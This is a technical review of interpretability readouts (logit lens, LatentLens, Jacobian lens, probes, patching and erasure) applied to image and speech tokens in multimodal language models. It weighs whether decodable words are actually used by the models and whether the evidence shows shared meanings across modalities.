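LatentLens can only return the nearest phrase in its store. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the best phrases for 20 image tokens and kept the versions with the highest similarity. This improved the match for 17 of the 20. One phrase about a white and black building with a peaked roof, with a similarity of 0.415, became "grand arched beige building", with a similarity of 0.463. For seven tokens, a different word replaced the original store's top word as the best match. The details in a LatentLens phrase therefore depend partly on which descriptions people happened to write.

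### Three readouts on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues compared the input-embedding lens, the logit lens and LatentLens on 15 models. They trained nine themselves, pairing three language models with three image encoders, and other developers had released the other six. They mostly tested 100 patches from 100 images at nine layers per model, and GPT-5 judged the top five words for each patch. Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the input-embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

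In the nine models they trained, LatentLens scores between 60% and 85% at almost every layer, although some OLMo-7B versions drop to about 53% at the last one. The released models vary far more:

| Released model | LatentLens, average over layers |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The six released models average about 58%, so the other nine must average about 75% to bring the overall figure to 68%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on a single training recipe with a frozen language model. For two of the larger released models, LatentLens finds a relevant word for only about a third of the tokens. Krojer and colleagues leave the reason open, but it can't be size alone, since Molmo-72B is the largest of the six and scores 78%.

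The older readouts mostly score between 11% and 35% on the released models. The exception is the input-embedding lens on Molmo-72B, which reaches 70%, eight points below LatentLens. With 100 patches, a score of 60% at one layer has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models could be sampling error. The overall gap between 68% and 24% is much too large for that.

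### How generous is the 68%?

The judge requires only one acceptable word out of five, and its instructions allow an "abstract" match to be anything related to the region or to the image as a whole. Of the words it accepted from LatentLens in ten of the models, 65% named something visible in the region, 19% were abstract and 16% described another part of the image. The most common abstract words were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which would fit a patch in almost any photograph.

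Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with the judge on 84.4% of them, which corresponds to the kappa of 0.68 mentioned earlier. The score would be too high if most of the roughly 160 disagreements were words that the judge accepted and the annotators didn't, but Krojer and colleagues report only the overall agreement.

The earlier training experiments roughly indicate how many tokens would pass without a real match. In OLMo-7B with CLIP, the fully trained model scored 72.3%, compared with about 12% for a barely trained connector and about 38% for the location task, where most accepted words were generic, such as "upper".

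A standard correction for guessing shows how much this matters. If a share t of tokens has a real match, and the judge accepts a share c of the rest anyway, the observed score is t + (1 − t) · c. An observed score of 0.723 gives t = 0.69 if c = 0.12, and t = 0.55 if c = 0.38. The higher value of c is probably too high, because "upper" may be a correct reading in a model that has learned to tell top from bottom. Even with that value, more than half of the tokens in this model seem to have a real match.

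The comparison with the logit lens is less secure, because the two readouts choose from different lists. LatentLens can return only words that people used to describe photographs, so almost any answer is plausible for some picture. The logit lens ranks the full vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of program code. In one randomly chosen example from Llama-3-8B with CLIP, the logit lens's top token is "GOLD", which fits the golden colours that the other readouts return, but the next is a code fragment beginning "Converter". If Krojer and colleagues had limited the logit lens to tokens that occur in the descriptions, some of the 44-point gap might have disappeared, though we can't tell how much.

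With a random 0.1% of its stored vectors, roughly 2,500, LatentLens still averaged 58.4% on three models, compared with 71.6% for the full store. So few vectors can't include a precise word for every patch. The result suggests that image tokens lie near text on a related topic, and that the judge accepts loosely related words fairly often. Giving the judge five words from a patch in another photograph would separate these two effects, because any acceptances would then reflect only the judge's leniency.

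### Image tokens enter the model resembling text from its middle layers

Because the store covers several layers, LatentLens also shows which layer's text representations an image token resembles most. Image tokens enter the language model at layer 0, but in OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most of their best matches at that layer are text representations from layer 8. From about layer 8 onward, image tokens match text from their own layer. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16 whichever layer the image token is in.

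Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they found it in all six released models too. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the jump is only to layer 4, and from layer 1 onward image tokens match text from their own layer. The store contains no text states from layer 0, so the search could not have returned the raw word vectors. But it contains states from layers 1, 2 and 4, and in OLMo-7B the layer 8 states were usually closer matches than these.

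A plausible explanation is that text and image tokens enter the language model at different stages of processing. A text token starts as a vector for an isolated word, and the layers gradually add its context. The image encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into each image token, so an image token is more like a word that the model has already interpreted in a sentence.

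The constant match to layer 16 in Qwen2-7B needs more caution. If text states at that layer lie near a direction that many hidden states share, they would be the closest match for almost anything. Krojer and colleagues' check for outlying dimensions doesn't rule this out, because a shared direction can involve many dimensions. Repeating the search with vectors from an untrained connector would help test this. If layer 16 still gave the best matches, the matches would reflect the text states and not the images.

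Even the best matches are far from identical. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B with CLIP, the image tokens' highest cosine similarities fall into two clusters, one at 0.15 to 0.2 and the other at 0.35 to 0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower cluster may consist of background patches. At a cosine of 0.4, only 16% of the image token's squared length lies along the direction of the matching text state (0.4² = 0.16), and at 0.15 about 2% does. LatentLens thus matches only a fairly small part of the vector to a word, and the rest may hold visual detail or something else.

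The layers of a frozen language model change image tokens very little, so the finding that these tokens are interpretable at every layer is weaker than it sounds. If the vector at layer 8 is almost the same as the vector at layer 0, finding "tower" at both is close to counting one result twice. Qwen2-VL-7B provides a better test, because its developers trained the language model on images as well. There, an image token's similarity to its input vector falls from 0.96 in the first layers to 0.10 in the last. LatentLens still makes more than half of the tokens interpretable on average, so its success doesn't depend on the vectors staying the same.

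### Patchscopes and the Jacobian lens

In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher copies a hidden state into a placeholder position in a second prompt, such as one that asks for a description of the item, and the model writes the answer. The answer can be a phrase of any length and isn't limited to a fixed list of reference vectors or captions. But it also depends on the second prompt and on what the model has learned, so a fluent description may contain details that were not in the hidden state. Krojer and colleagues left Patchscopes out of their comparison because they wanted readouts that use the model's vectors directly, so it has no score to compare with the 68%.

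The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Gurnee and colleagues that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to general readers in July 2026. To estimate the effect of a small change to a hidden state at layer l, the lens uses a matrix of average derivatives of the final hidden states, at the same position and at later ones:

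J_l = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l), over all positions t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

The lens then decodes a hidden state h as

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this lens is the logit lens. In the toy model, suppose a small change along the first axis in a middle layer moves the final state by the same amount in the direction (0, −1), and a change along the second axis moves it in the direction (1, 0). Then J · (−1, 2) = −1 · (0, −1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (2, 1), and the lens returns "cat". Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model has to work out an intermediate step, the tuned lens, which learns to imitate the output, tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

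The Jacobian lens is better at finding such unspoken steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens reads "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. LatentLens could also return "spider" if the hidden state resembled text about spiders, but this would not show that the state makes the model more likely to say the word. But the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, where LatentLens already works on image tokens. In its basic form, the Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token. The concepts it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

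The paper's opening examples include one image, a picture of a face, and the lens shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has recognised it as a face. The paper gives this as an illustration, without a success rate. In principle, the method should suit image tokens, because it counts effects on later positions, including those where the model writes its answer. But Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivatives over prompts that resemble pretraining data. If these were mostly text, the matrix describes how words affect later words, and an image patch may act differently. That could explain why the informal test on LLaVA-1.5 found no advantage over the logit lens. A more suitable version to test would average only over image positions and their effects on the answer.

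### Three readouts on the same speech

In speech, each word has a correct answer, so we can compare readouts without a judge. Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens, LatentLens and linear probes to three interleaved speech models. They modified LatentLens by averaging all the stored occurrences of a word into one vector per layer and comparing each speech token only with text from the same layer. The stored words were the test words plus random distractors, taken from ordinary web text.

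Sternberg and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier as the probe for each model and layer, using 5 million speech positions with known words and keeping the speech model frozen. Each probe's classes are the 10,000 most frequent text tokens, plus any test words missing from that list. The table shows how often the word being spoken ranked in the top ten at any of its positions, in any layer. The numbers in brackets are for control words of similar frequency.

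| Model | Recordings | Logit lens | LatentLens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B | synthetic | 61.9% | 68.1% (14.8%) | 87.7% (9.3%) |
| SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B | natural | 71.7% | 40.3% (6.3%) | 89.4% (8.2%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, more interleaved data | synthetic | 49.0% | 71.9% (16.0%) | 81.7% (13.1%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, more interleaved data | natural | 57.7% | 51.7% (6.8%) | 87.7% (10.6%) |
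| Qwen2.5-3B | synthetic | 32.9% | 58.7% (15.7%) | 87.1% (3.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | natural | 40.8% | 43.6% (5.7%) | 88.0% (2.9%) |

The ranking of models by how well they transcribe internally depends on the readout. On the synthetic prompts, Qwen2.5-3B scores much lower than SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B with the logit lens, but the probes recover almost the same share of words from both. Much of that gap therefore seems to come from how well the models' hidden states fit the unembedding matrix, not from whether they identify the word. Of the two Llama models, the one with more interleaved data scores lower with the logit lens but higher with LatentLens, on both kinds of recording.

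LatentLens does worse than the logit lens on natural speech for both Llama models, although it does better on the synthetic prompts. For SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B, LatentLens recovers 76.3% of words in VCTK, a collection of read sentences, but only 24.5% in spoken Wikipedia articles and 26.3% in European Parliament speeches. The overall figure is 40.3%, below the unweighted average of about 52% across the seven collections, presumably because the collections with the longest recordings contribute the most words and have the lowest scores.

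Part of the drop may have occurred because more stored words could take the top ten places. Natural recordings contain many more different words than the short prompts, and the store may have grown to include them. The lower scores for control words fit this explanation. Averaging may also lower the scores, because a single vector for "right" has to represent a direction, a legal claim and a correct answer. Storing each occurrence separately, as Krojer and colleagues did, would avoid that problem.

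All three readouts find the spoken word most often in the later middle layers and much less often near the output. The logit lens's drop could just mean that speech units outrank text tokens there. But the probes choose only among text tokens, so their drop must mean that the word becomes harder to recover with a linear classifier as the model prepares its next sound.

### What a probe can find, and why it proves less

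A probe can find information that has no corresponding word, as the earlier results on speakers and speaking styles showed. Probes also work when the model stores information in an unusual direction, because training the probe can find that direction. They are usually the most sensitive of these tools for detecting whether information is present at all.

Probes are flexible, which makes their success harder to interpret. In a model with 3,072 dimensions, such as Llama-3.2-3B, a probe with 10,000 labels has about 31 million adjustable weights. With enough training examples, it may combine information that the model itself never combines.

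The next-word results show how this can happen. On natural speech, the probes for SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B have the next word in their top ten 57.4% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the logit lens and 20.0% for LatentLens. But a probe that can recognise "united" in a hidden state can learn from its training examples that "states" and "kingdom" often follow, even if the speech model has made no such prediction. The scores also suggest that the probes learned something from their training recordings, because they reach 70.9% for the next word on People's Speech, the collection they were trained on, but between 39.4% and 57.6% on the other six collections. Comparing the probes with a simple table of which words tend to follow each other would show how much of their next-word accuracy depends on the speech model.

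Probes for the current word are safer from this problem, but a high score is still weak evidence that the model represents speech as text. Suppose we swapped the labels so that every spoken "cat" was labelled "banana", every "dog" was labelled "Tuesday", and so on through the vocabulary. A probe trained and tested on these labels would score just as well, because it only has to tell the words apart. The logit lens and LatentLens would score close to zero, because they take their reference vectors from the model's own text representations. They return "cat" for the spoken word only if its hidden state resembles the model's representation of the written word.

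Probes would be most informative on the models where the logit lens finds almost nothing, such as the text-pretrained Llama model trained on speech and text without interleaving. Sternberg and colleagues didn't run probes on that model. A probe score near 88% would mean the model can identify spoken words without representing them as text, and that interleaving mainly changes how it represents them. A low score would mean interleaving helps the model recognise the words.

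## Does the model use what the lens reads?

A word can be readable at an image patch or a moment of speech and still have no effect on the answer. The model generates its answer at the text positions, and information about the image or sound reaches them only through attention. Attention copies some directions of a hidden state more strongly than others. The unembedding matrix that the lens applies may pick up a direction that attention barely copies.

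The earlier toy model shows how the logit lens's output can change without changing the answer. For the hidden state (2, 1), the lens returns "cat". If attention copies only the second number to the answer's position, changing the state to (0, 1) makes the lens return "dog", but the answer stays the same because its position still receives a 1.

Depth matters too, because a word that becomes readable only in the last layer's output at an image position can't affect the answer.

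Researchers can test whether the model uses what the lens reads by changing a hidden state and checking whether the answer changes. Replacing an image patch's whole vector tests whether the model needs anything at that position. Removing only the direction for "cat" from that vector tests the lens reading much more directly.

### Readable words and factual accuracy

The weakest evidence comes from comparing models. Sternberg and colleagues paired true statements, such as that a banana is yellow, with false ones, such as that it is red. A speech model scores a point when it gives the true statement the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Models in which the lens can read more spoken words also tend to score higher on this test. Sternberg and colleagues call this a positive association and don't claim that one causes the other.

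Text pretraining and interleaving make spoken words readable, and they could also help a model retrieve facts from speech. Training could therefore produce the association even if the model doesn't use the readable words. A direct test would be to remove the direction for "banana" from the hidden states at the speech positions and score fact retrieval again.

### Removing an object's patches

Neo and colleagues replaced the connector's outputs at chosen input positions with an average image vector, then asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of originally correct identifications that the model no longer made after the replacement.

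| Positions replaced | Number | Descriptions | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches | 12.6 on average | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object's patches and their neighbours | 33.4 on average | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Positions with most influence on a "Yes" | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random positions | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the information about an object is therefore in its own patches and those next to them. Register tokens mattered little, since only 5.1% of the descriptions were lost when they were replaced.

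Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 images, but the percentages in the first three rows for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that they come from only 39 images. Even so, the difference between 72% and 2% is too large to be due to chance. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, lost 82.9% of its descriptions when Neo and colleagues replaced the object and its neighbours, and 8.5% when they replaced 40 random positions.

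Neo and colleagues kept a picture only if the model stopped naming the object once noise covered it, so they already knew that the object's pixels mattered. The new finding is that CLIP, which can move information anywhere in the picture, leaves most of the information about the object near it.

None of this shows that the word-like form of the hidden states matters. Neo and colleagues replaced the vectors before the first layer of the language model, many layers before the logit lens usually finds an object's name in LLaVA-1.5. Replacing them that early removes the object's shape, colour and texture along with any word that would have formed later. A model that never formed the word "dog" at its image positions could therefore lose just as many correct answers.

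The second experiment left the patches unchanged but blocked attention from them to the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. It used 100 open questions and blocked attention in windows of about ten layers. Blocking the object's patches and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 0.82 of its normal level. Performance was 0.89 of normal for layers 21 to 31, and 0.99 or higher for the two earliest windows. Object information therefore reaches the last position directly from the patches, mainly in the middle and late layers.

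Performance was still 0.67 with attention blocked in every layer. Much of the information must therefore take another route, probably through the words of the question, which come after the image and can attend to it. Blocking has its largest effect in layers 15 to 24, but object names are most readable at layer 25.7 on average. Some of the information thus seems to leave the patches before the lens reads it best. This fits poorly with the idea that the model uses the words we read, although windows of ten layers give only rough timing.

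The model may not use some of the words the lens reads, such as the numbers at background patches in the picture of apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced the inputs at those positions, the model's description didn't change.

However, the numbers stayed readable after the replacement, so the experiment can't show that the model ignores them. Testing that would require removing the numbers themselves from the later hidden states.

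### Removing the direction of a word

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, came closer to such a test. They first scored each object with the logit lens, using the highest-probability rule described earlier. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, objects in the picture scored higher than absent ones. They report that using these scores to detect hallucinated objects improved mean average precision by 22.45% in one model and 47.17% in the other.

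They then edited the image positions to remove an object. Let k be the hidden state at an image position and t the hidden state of the object's written name, taken from a chosen layer of the same model. If k · t is positive, the edit is:

k′ = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of k that lies along t. Jiang and colleagues applied the edit to every image position in one layer and generated a new caption. In the table, "mentions lost" is the share of mentioned objects that disappeared from the caption when the edit removed one object at a time. The last two columns show the effect of removing all objects of one kind together.

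| Objects removed | Mentions lost, InstructBLIP | Mentions lost, LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with a hallucinated object, InstructBLIP | Captions with a hallucinated object, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| Hallucinated objects | 83.3% | 86.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |
| Real objects | 16.2% | 6.9% | 58.3% | 52.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that a direction tied to a word affects what the model says about an image. The last row also serves as a control. Editing hidden states along the directions of real objects didn't reduce hallucinations, so the reduction in the row above depends on which direction is edited.

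The same row also limits the conclusion, because LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned a real object about 93% of the time after the edit. The model therefore seldom depends on this one direction in this one layer to mention objects that are in the picture. Later layers may rebuild the direction from what remains of the hidden state, or the model may recognise a dog from its fur and legs without using the direction. Repeating the edit in every later layer would help separate these explanations.

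The strength of the edit also makes the results harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the greatest effect, which for LLaVA-1.5 meant α = 3.5. In the toy model with k = (2, 1) and t = (1, 0), setting α = 1 gives (0, 1), which has no component along the "cat" direction. Setting α = 3.5 gives (−5, 1), which points strongly away from "cat". A model might react to that reversal even if it had made little use of the original "cat" component. Results at α = 1 would therefore be better evidence of use, even if the edit removed fewer hallucinations.

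The edited direction also differs from the one the logit lens uses, because it comes from the hidden state of a written word partway through the model (layer 21 for LLaVA-1.5). This makes it closer to a LatentLens reference vector than to a row of the unembedding matrix. The logit lens helps to choose which objects to remove, because a user with a new picture doesn't know which are hallucinated. When the objects were chosen using the lens, the method reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7%.

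### Copying and skipping layers in Qwen3-Omni

Fan and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. They chose ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the audio features and incorrectly with those features set to zero. They then copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the run with the features into the run without them, one group of layers at a time.

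| Layers copied | Correct answers restored | Share of the gap in answer scores recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early (before 17) | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle (17 to 38) | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late (after 38) | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

The model clearly uses the information at the audio positions, but by the late layers it has already moved what it needs to the text positions. The real recording had its largest advantage over a different one in those late layers, so in these clips the words that the lens reads most easily at the audio positions appear too late to affect the answer. With only ten clips, 0 out of 10 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

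Patching shows only roughly where the model uses sound, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Restoring an early layer lets the model recompute everything after it, so success there doesn't show which layer uses the sound. Copying the middle layers at the text positions instead of the audio positions also restored nine of the ten answers, so the text positions had already taken in much of the relevant information by those layers.

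Each patch also replaces the entire hidden state, so patching the roar would restore its loudness, pitch and timbre along with anything that decodes as "lion". Copying only the part along the "lion" direction would test whether the word-like part is enough.

Fan and colleagues also removed one layer at a time by passing its input straight to the next layer. Across 40 clips, skipping the first layer reduced accuracy by 65 points, and skipping any interior layer reduced it by at most 10. They conclude that the model takes in the sound at the first layer. But skipping that layer also affects how the model processes the written question. A text-only version of the test would show how much of the loss comes from that.

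For the Kennedy clip, "assassination" disappeared from the audio positions only when one of the first two layers was skipped, and the model failed to give a valid answer only when the last layer was skipped. Skipping any single layer still left the answer readable. This is consistent with many layers contributing to the answer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the readable words, since skipping most layers left them in place.

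### Erasing text from speech models

Billa tried to remove text information from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with LEACE. This method takes hidden states and labels, finds the directions a linear classifier could use to predict the labels, and removes those directions while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For the main text condition, the labels were the first words of the recordings, which gave 159 dimensions to remove. Billa erased these dimensions at nine layers at once, and continued to do so while the model wrote its answer. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy.

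| Information removed | Dimensions | News topic | Sentiment | Common sense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| First word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% |
| (Chance) | – | 25% | 50% | 20% | 14% |

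Qwen2-Audio also fell to 0.0% on every task when Billa removed the first-word directions. Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary for these models to do the tasks.

The scores are too low to support that conclusion. A model that had lost all information about the recording but could still pick one of two sentiment labels would be right about half the time. A score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. The erasure also acts on the text the model generates, so it may destroy the model's ability to write an answer as well as the information about what the speaker said.

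Random directions are a weak control for this kind of damage. Hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others, so 159 random directions out of about 4,000 may miss most of the important ones. Removing two dimensions for pitch and energy reduced sentiment accuracy by 15.7 points, even though the voices were synthetic and the task should depend on the words. A better experiment would erase text information only at the audio positions and compare the effect with that of erasing other directions along which the hidden states vary as much.

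Billa also tested the lens output directly by giving the text that the logit lens produced at layer 31 of Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. If this text contains what Ultravox relies on, the two models should give the same answers. The table shows their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Agreement with Ultravox | Accuracy from the lens text | Ultravox's accuracy |
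|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.943 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.141 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Common sense | 0.253 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.154 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

A few readable words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic. The lens text is almost useless for judging sentiment, yet Ultravox answers 84% of the sentiment questions correctly. It must be using information missing from the lens text, such as a "not" that never ranks first or a word that is clearer in another layer.

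The agreement on news doesn't prove that Ultravox uses the readable words either, because two systems can recognise a football story from different evidence and choose the same label. The test shows that the words are sufficient for the task. We would have to intervene on them to find out whether Ultravox needs them.

Conversely, a model can retain information that it doesn't use much, as Ultravox seems to do with pitch and energy. Linear probes could still predict energy well at layer 31 (R² = 0.83) and pitch less well (0.31). Removing both lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, two tasks where the voice should help.

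### Wrong answers when the right one is readable

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how common two kinds of error are when LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about colour, material and shape in images. Suppose a model calls a red traffic light green. In an error of encoding, the hidden states don't contain enough information to support "red". In an error of use, they do, but the model answers "green" anyway.

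The rank-based method described earlier tests for the right attribute by checking whether "red" outranks the other colours at the patches inside the object's box. A second test checks whether the model has located the object. If the model answers wrongly even though both tests are positive, the paper counts the answer as an error of use. By this count, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's are errors of use.

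The tests can be mistaken in both directions, so the paper also derives bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the information is present, and let m be the share in which the tests don't find it. These misses include errors where the information is absent and the tests correctly find nothing. If a is the rate at which that happens when the information is absent, then:

m ≥ a · (1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m / a

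Nobody can measure *a* directly because nobody knows which hidden states lack the information. The paper adds enough noise to the object to weaken the evidence without changing the right answer, then measures how often the tests find nothing. It assumes that *a* is at least this high.

For LLaVA, m is 15.6%. The published bound implies that the tests find nothing in about 69.3% of the noisy versions, which gives:

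μ ≥ 1 − 0.156 / 0.693 ≈ 0.775

So at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors would be errors of use, as would at least 61.0% of Qwen's. A similar argument, using pictures with the background blurred so that the object stands out, gives an upper bound on this share. Blurring raises LLaVA's detection rate only slightly, to 88.8%, so its upper bound is roughly 95–97%, which rules out very little.

The lower bound is reliable only if its assumption about noise holds. As the noise increased from 0% to 90%, detection among LLaVA's errors fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, so the tests depend on the object's appearance and not just on typical colours, such as yellow for bananas. The bound uses 30% noise, which is cautious because heavier noise would have produced a higher bound. But missing information in an ordinary photograph may not resemble random noise. A shadow or reflection could make the tests detect the right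 colour by accident more often than noise does.

The labels may also inflate the share of errors of use. The paper merges the dataset's descriptions into broader categories to create short answer lists. For example, "octagonal" becomes "triangular", "off white" becomes "grey", and "beige" becomes "white". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is then marked wrong because of a convention it has no access to. The classifiers in the tests are trained on the same labels, so they may partly adapt to them. Checking a sample of the errors by hand would show how often this happens.

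Even with accurate labels, an error of use may occur because the model attended to the wrong object, rather than because it found the answer and then ignored it. The tests use the object's box and a list of possible answers, but the model has to find the object in a scene with an average of 17 objects.

The paper tests this possibility by increasing the attention that text positions pay to the patches inside the object's box. The change multiplies the attention weights on those patches by about 7.4 before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. It corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the tests had found the information, and 12% of the others. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong.

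The higher correction rate supports the distinction between the two kinds of error. But about three-quarters of the supposed errors of use remained, so too little attention to the object can't fully explain them, at least judging by a change of this size. Some of the 12% may have been corrected by luck, and others may be cases where the tests missed information the model could use.

Increasing attention to an object passes on everything in its hidden states, including visual detail that doesn't decode as a word. A more direct test would swap the directions for "red" and "green" in the hidden states at a traffic light's patches and leave the rest unchanged. If the model's answer switched colour too, the model would be using the colour that the lens reads.

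## Does decodability show that text, images and speech share meanings?

When the lens returns "cat" at a patch showing a cat, it is tempting to conclude that the photograph and the written word mean the same thing inside the model. That conclusion combines three claims, which don't have to be true together:

- Pointing: the image state gives a high score to the unembedding vector for "cat".
- Nearness: the image state lies close to the hidden state that the written word "cat" produces in the same model.
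- Shared use: the later layers treat the two states alike.

A logit-lens reading is evidence only that the hidden state points toward a word's output vector, because the lens would return a word even if most of the state encoded texture or pitch.

Adding a third dimension to the toy model shows that two hidden states can decode to the same word without being near each other. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "the". Suppose a patch of a cat has the hidden state (2, 1, 6) and the written word "cat" has (2, 1, −1). Both states score 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 1.5 for "the", so the lens returns "cat" for both. But their cosine similarity is −1 / (6.40 × 2.45) ≈ −0.06, which makes them almost perpendicular.

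Whether later layers use the patch and the word in the same way depends on which numbers they read. If they read only the first number, they treat the two alike, even though the states are far apart. But a neuron that responds only when the third number is negative would respond to the word and not to the patch. It also wouldn't respond to a state of (2, 1, 1), even though that state's cosine similarity to the word's state is 0.67. Closeness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two states to be used in the same way.

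### Pictures resemble their own captions

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for shared meanings. It proposes that a language model represents similar meanings similarly in its middle layers, whatever the language or modality of the input. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from regions that specialise in sight, hearing and so on.

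They tested this on 1,000 COCO photographs with captions, using LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between each photograph and its caption and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. In both models, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. SALMONN gave the same result for 1,000 ten-second sound clips and their labels, such as "duck quacking".

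These results support only relative nearness. A photograph with a similarity of 0.12 to its own caption and 0.10 to the others would pass the test, although both figures are low. Most mismatched captions also describe a completely different scene, so a rough match of topic would be enough to pass.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter control for written sentences. They compared sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation of their meaning, and with the same notation after swapping the two names. In most models, the correct notation was closer to the sentence than the swapped one, which shared vocabulary can't explain. They report no equivalent control for images. Winoground could be used for one, because its captions come in pairs that use the same words in a different order.

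They also applied the logit lens to four single-colour images in LLaVA. In the best layers, the correct colour word ranked first at just over 20% of the 2,304 patches. The prompt asked about the colour before the image appeared, which could have made colour words more likely in general, but they at least partly controlled for this by comparing the result with how often "white" ranked first. On photographs, LLaVA's patches gave the name of the object shown a much higher probability than the name of a random object. In Chameleon this happened in only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so Chameleon shows some nearness but hardly any pointing.

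### An encoder that never learned from text

LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP, was trained with captions, which could explain much of this similarity. But Krojer and colleagues also found relevant words for most image tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. If a language model places "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "truck", a vision model would tend to arrange photographs of them the same way. A connector would then only have to align two similar arrangements.

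However, the connector was trained on captions, and that training could have created the match. If DINOv2's vectors distinguish cats from trucks, a connector can learn to send cat vectors towards "cat" and truck vectors towards "truck", even if the two maps have nothing else in common. We could test this by removing every zebra from the training images and captions and using a linear connector. Zebra patches should still land near text about zebras if the maps are similar, but there would be no particular reason to expect this if the connector learned each match separately.

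The DINOv2 result therefore supports the claim that image tokens lie near related words in the model's representations, but not the claim that the model uses the two in the same way. Krojer and colleagues say that they have not studied whether the words they find affect the model's behaviour.

### Building a picture from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, work in reverse, from a word to an image. They run a word such as "Jupiter" through Gemma 3 4B, take its hidden state at a chosen layer and subtract the average state of 100 other words. Then they adjust a plain grey image over 600 steps until its patch states, minus the average for plain grey, point in the same direction as that difference. Random shifts and added noise discourage patterns that would work only on this model. Finally, they ask GPT-5, which played no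 part in making the image, to name what it shows.

The experiment covered over 100 concepts. When the question gave the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations in images built from layer 1. There are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and the animal result is based on ten animals. Without the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable.

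Even so, GPT-5 probably could not have named the animals unless Gemma's state for the word held information about how the animal looks. This is evidence that text and image states are close in a layer where the logit lens usually finds little. GPT-5's recognition of the images fell sharply in the middle layers, where the semantic hub hypothesis predicts the most sharing. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that an unrecognisable image may only mean that their search failed, so their results are a lower bound.

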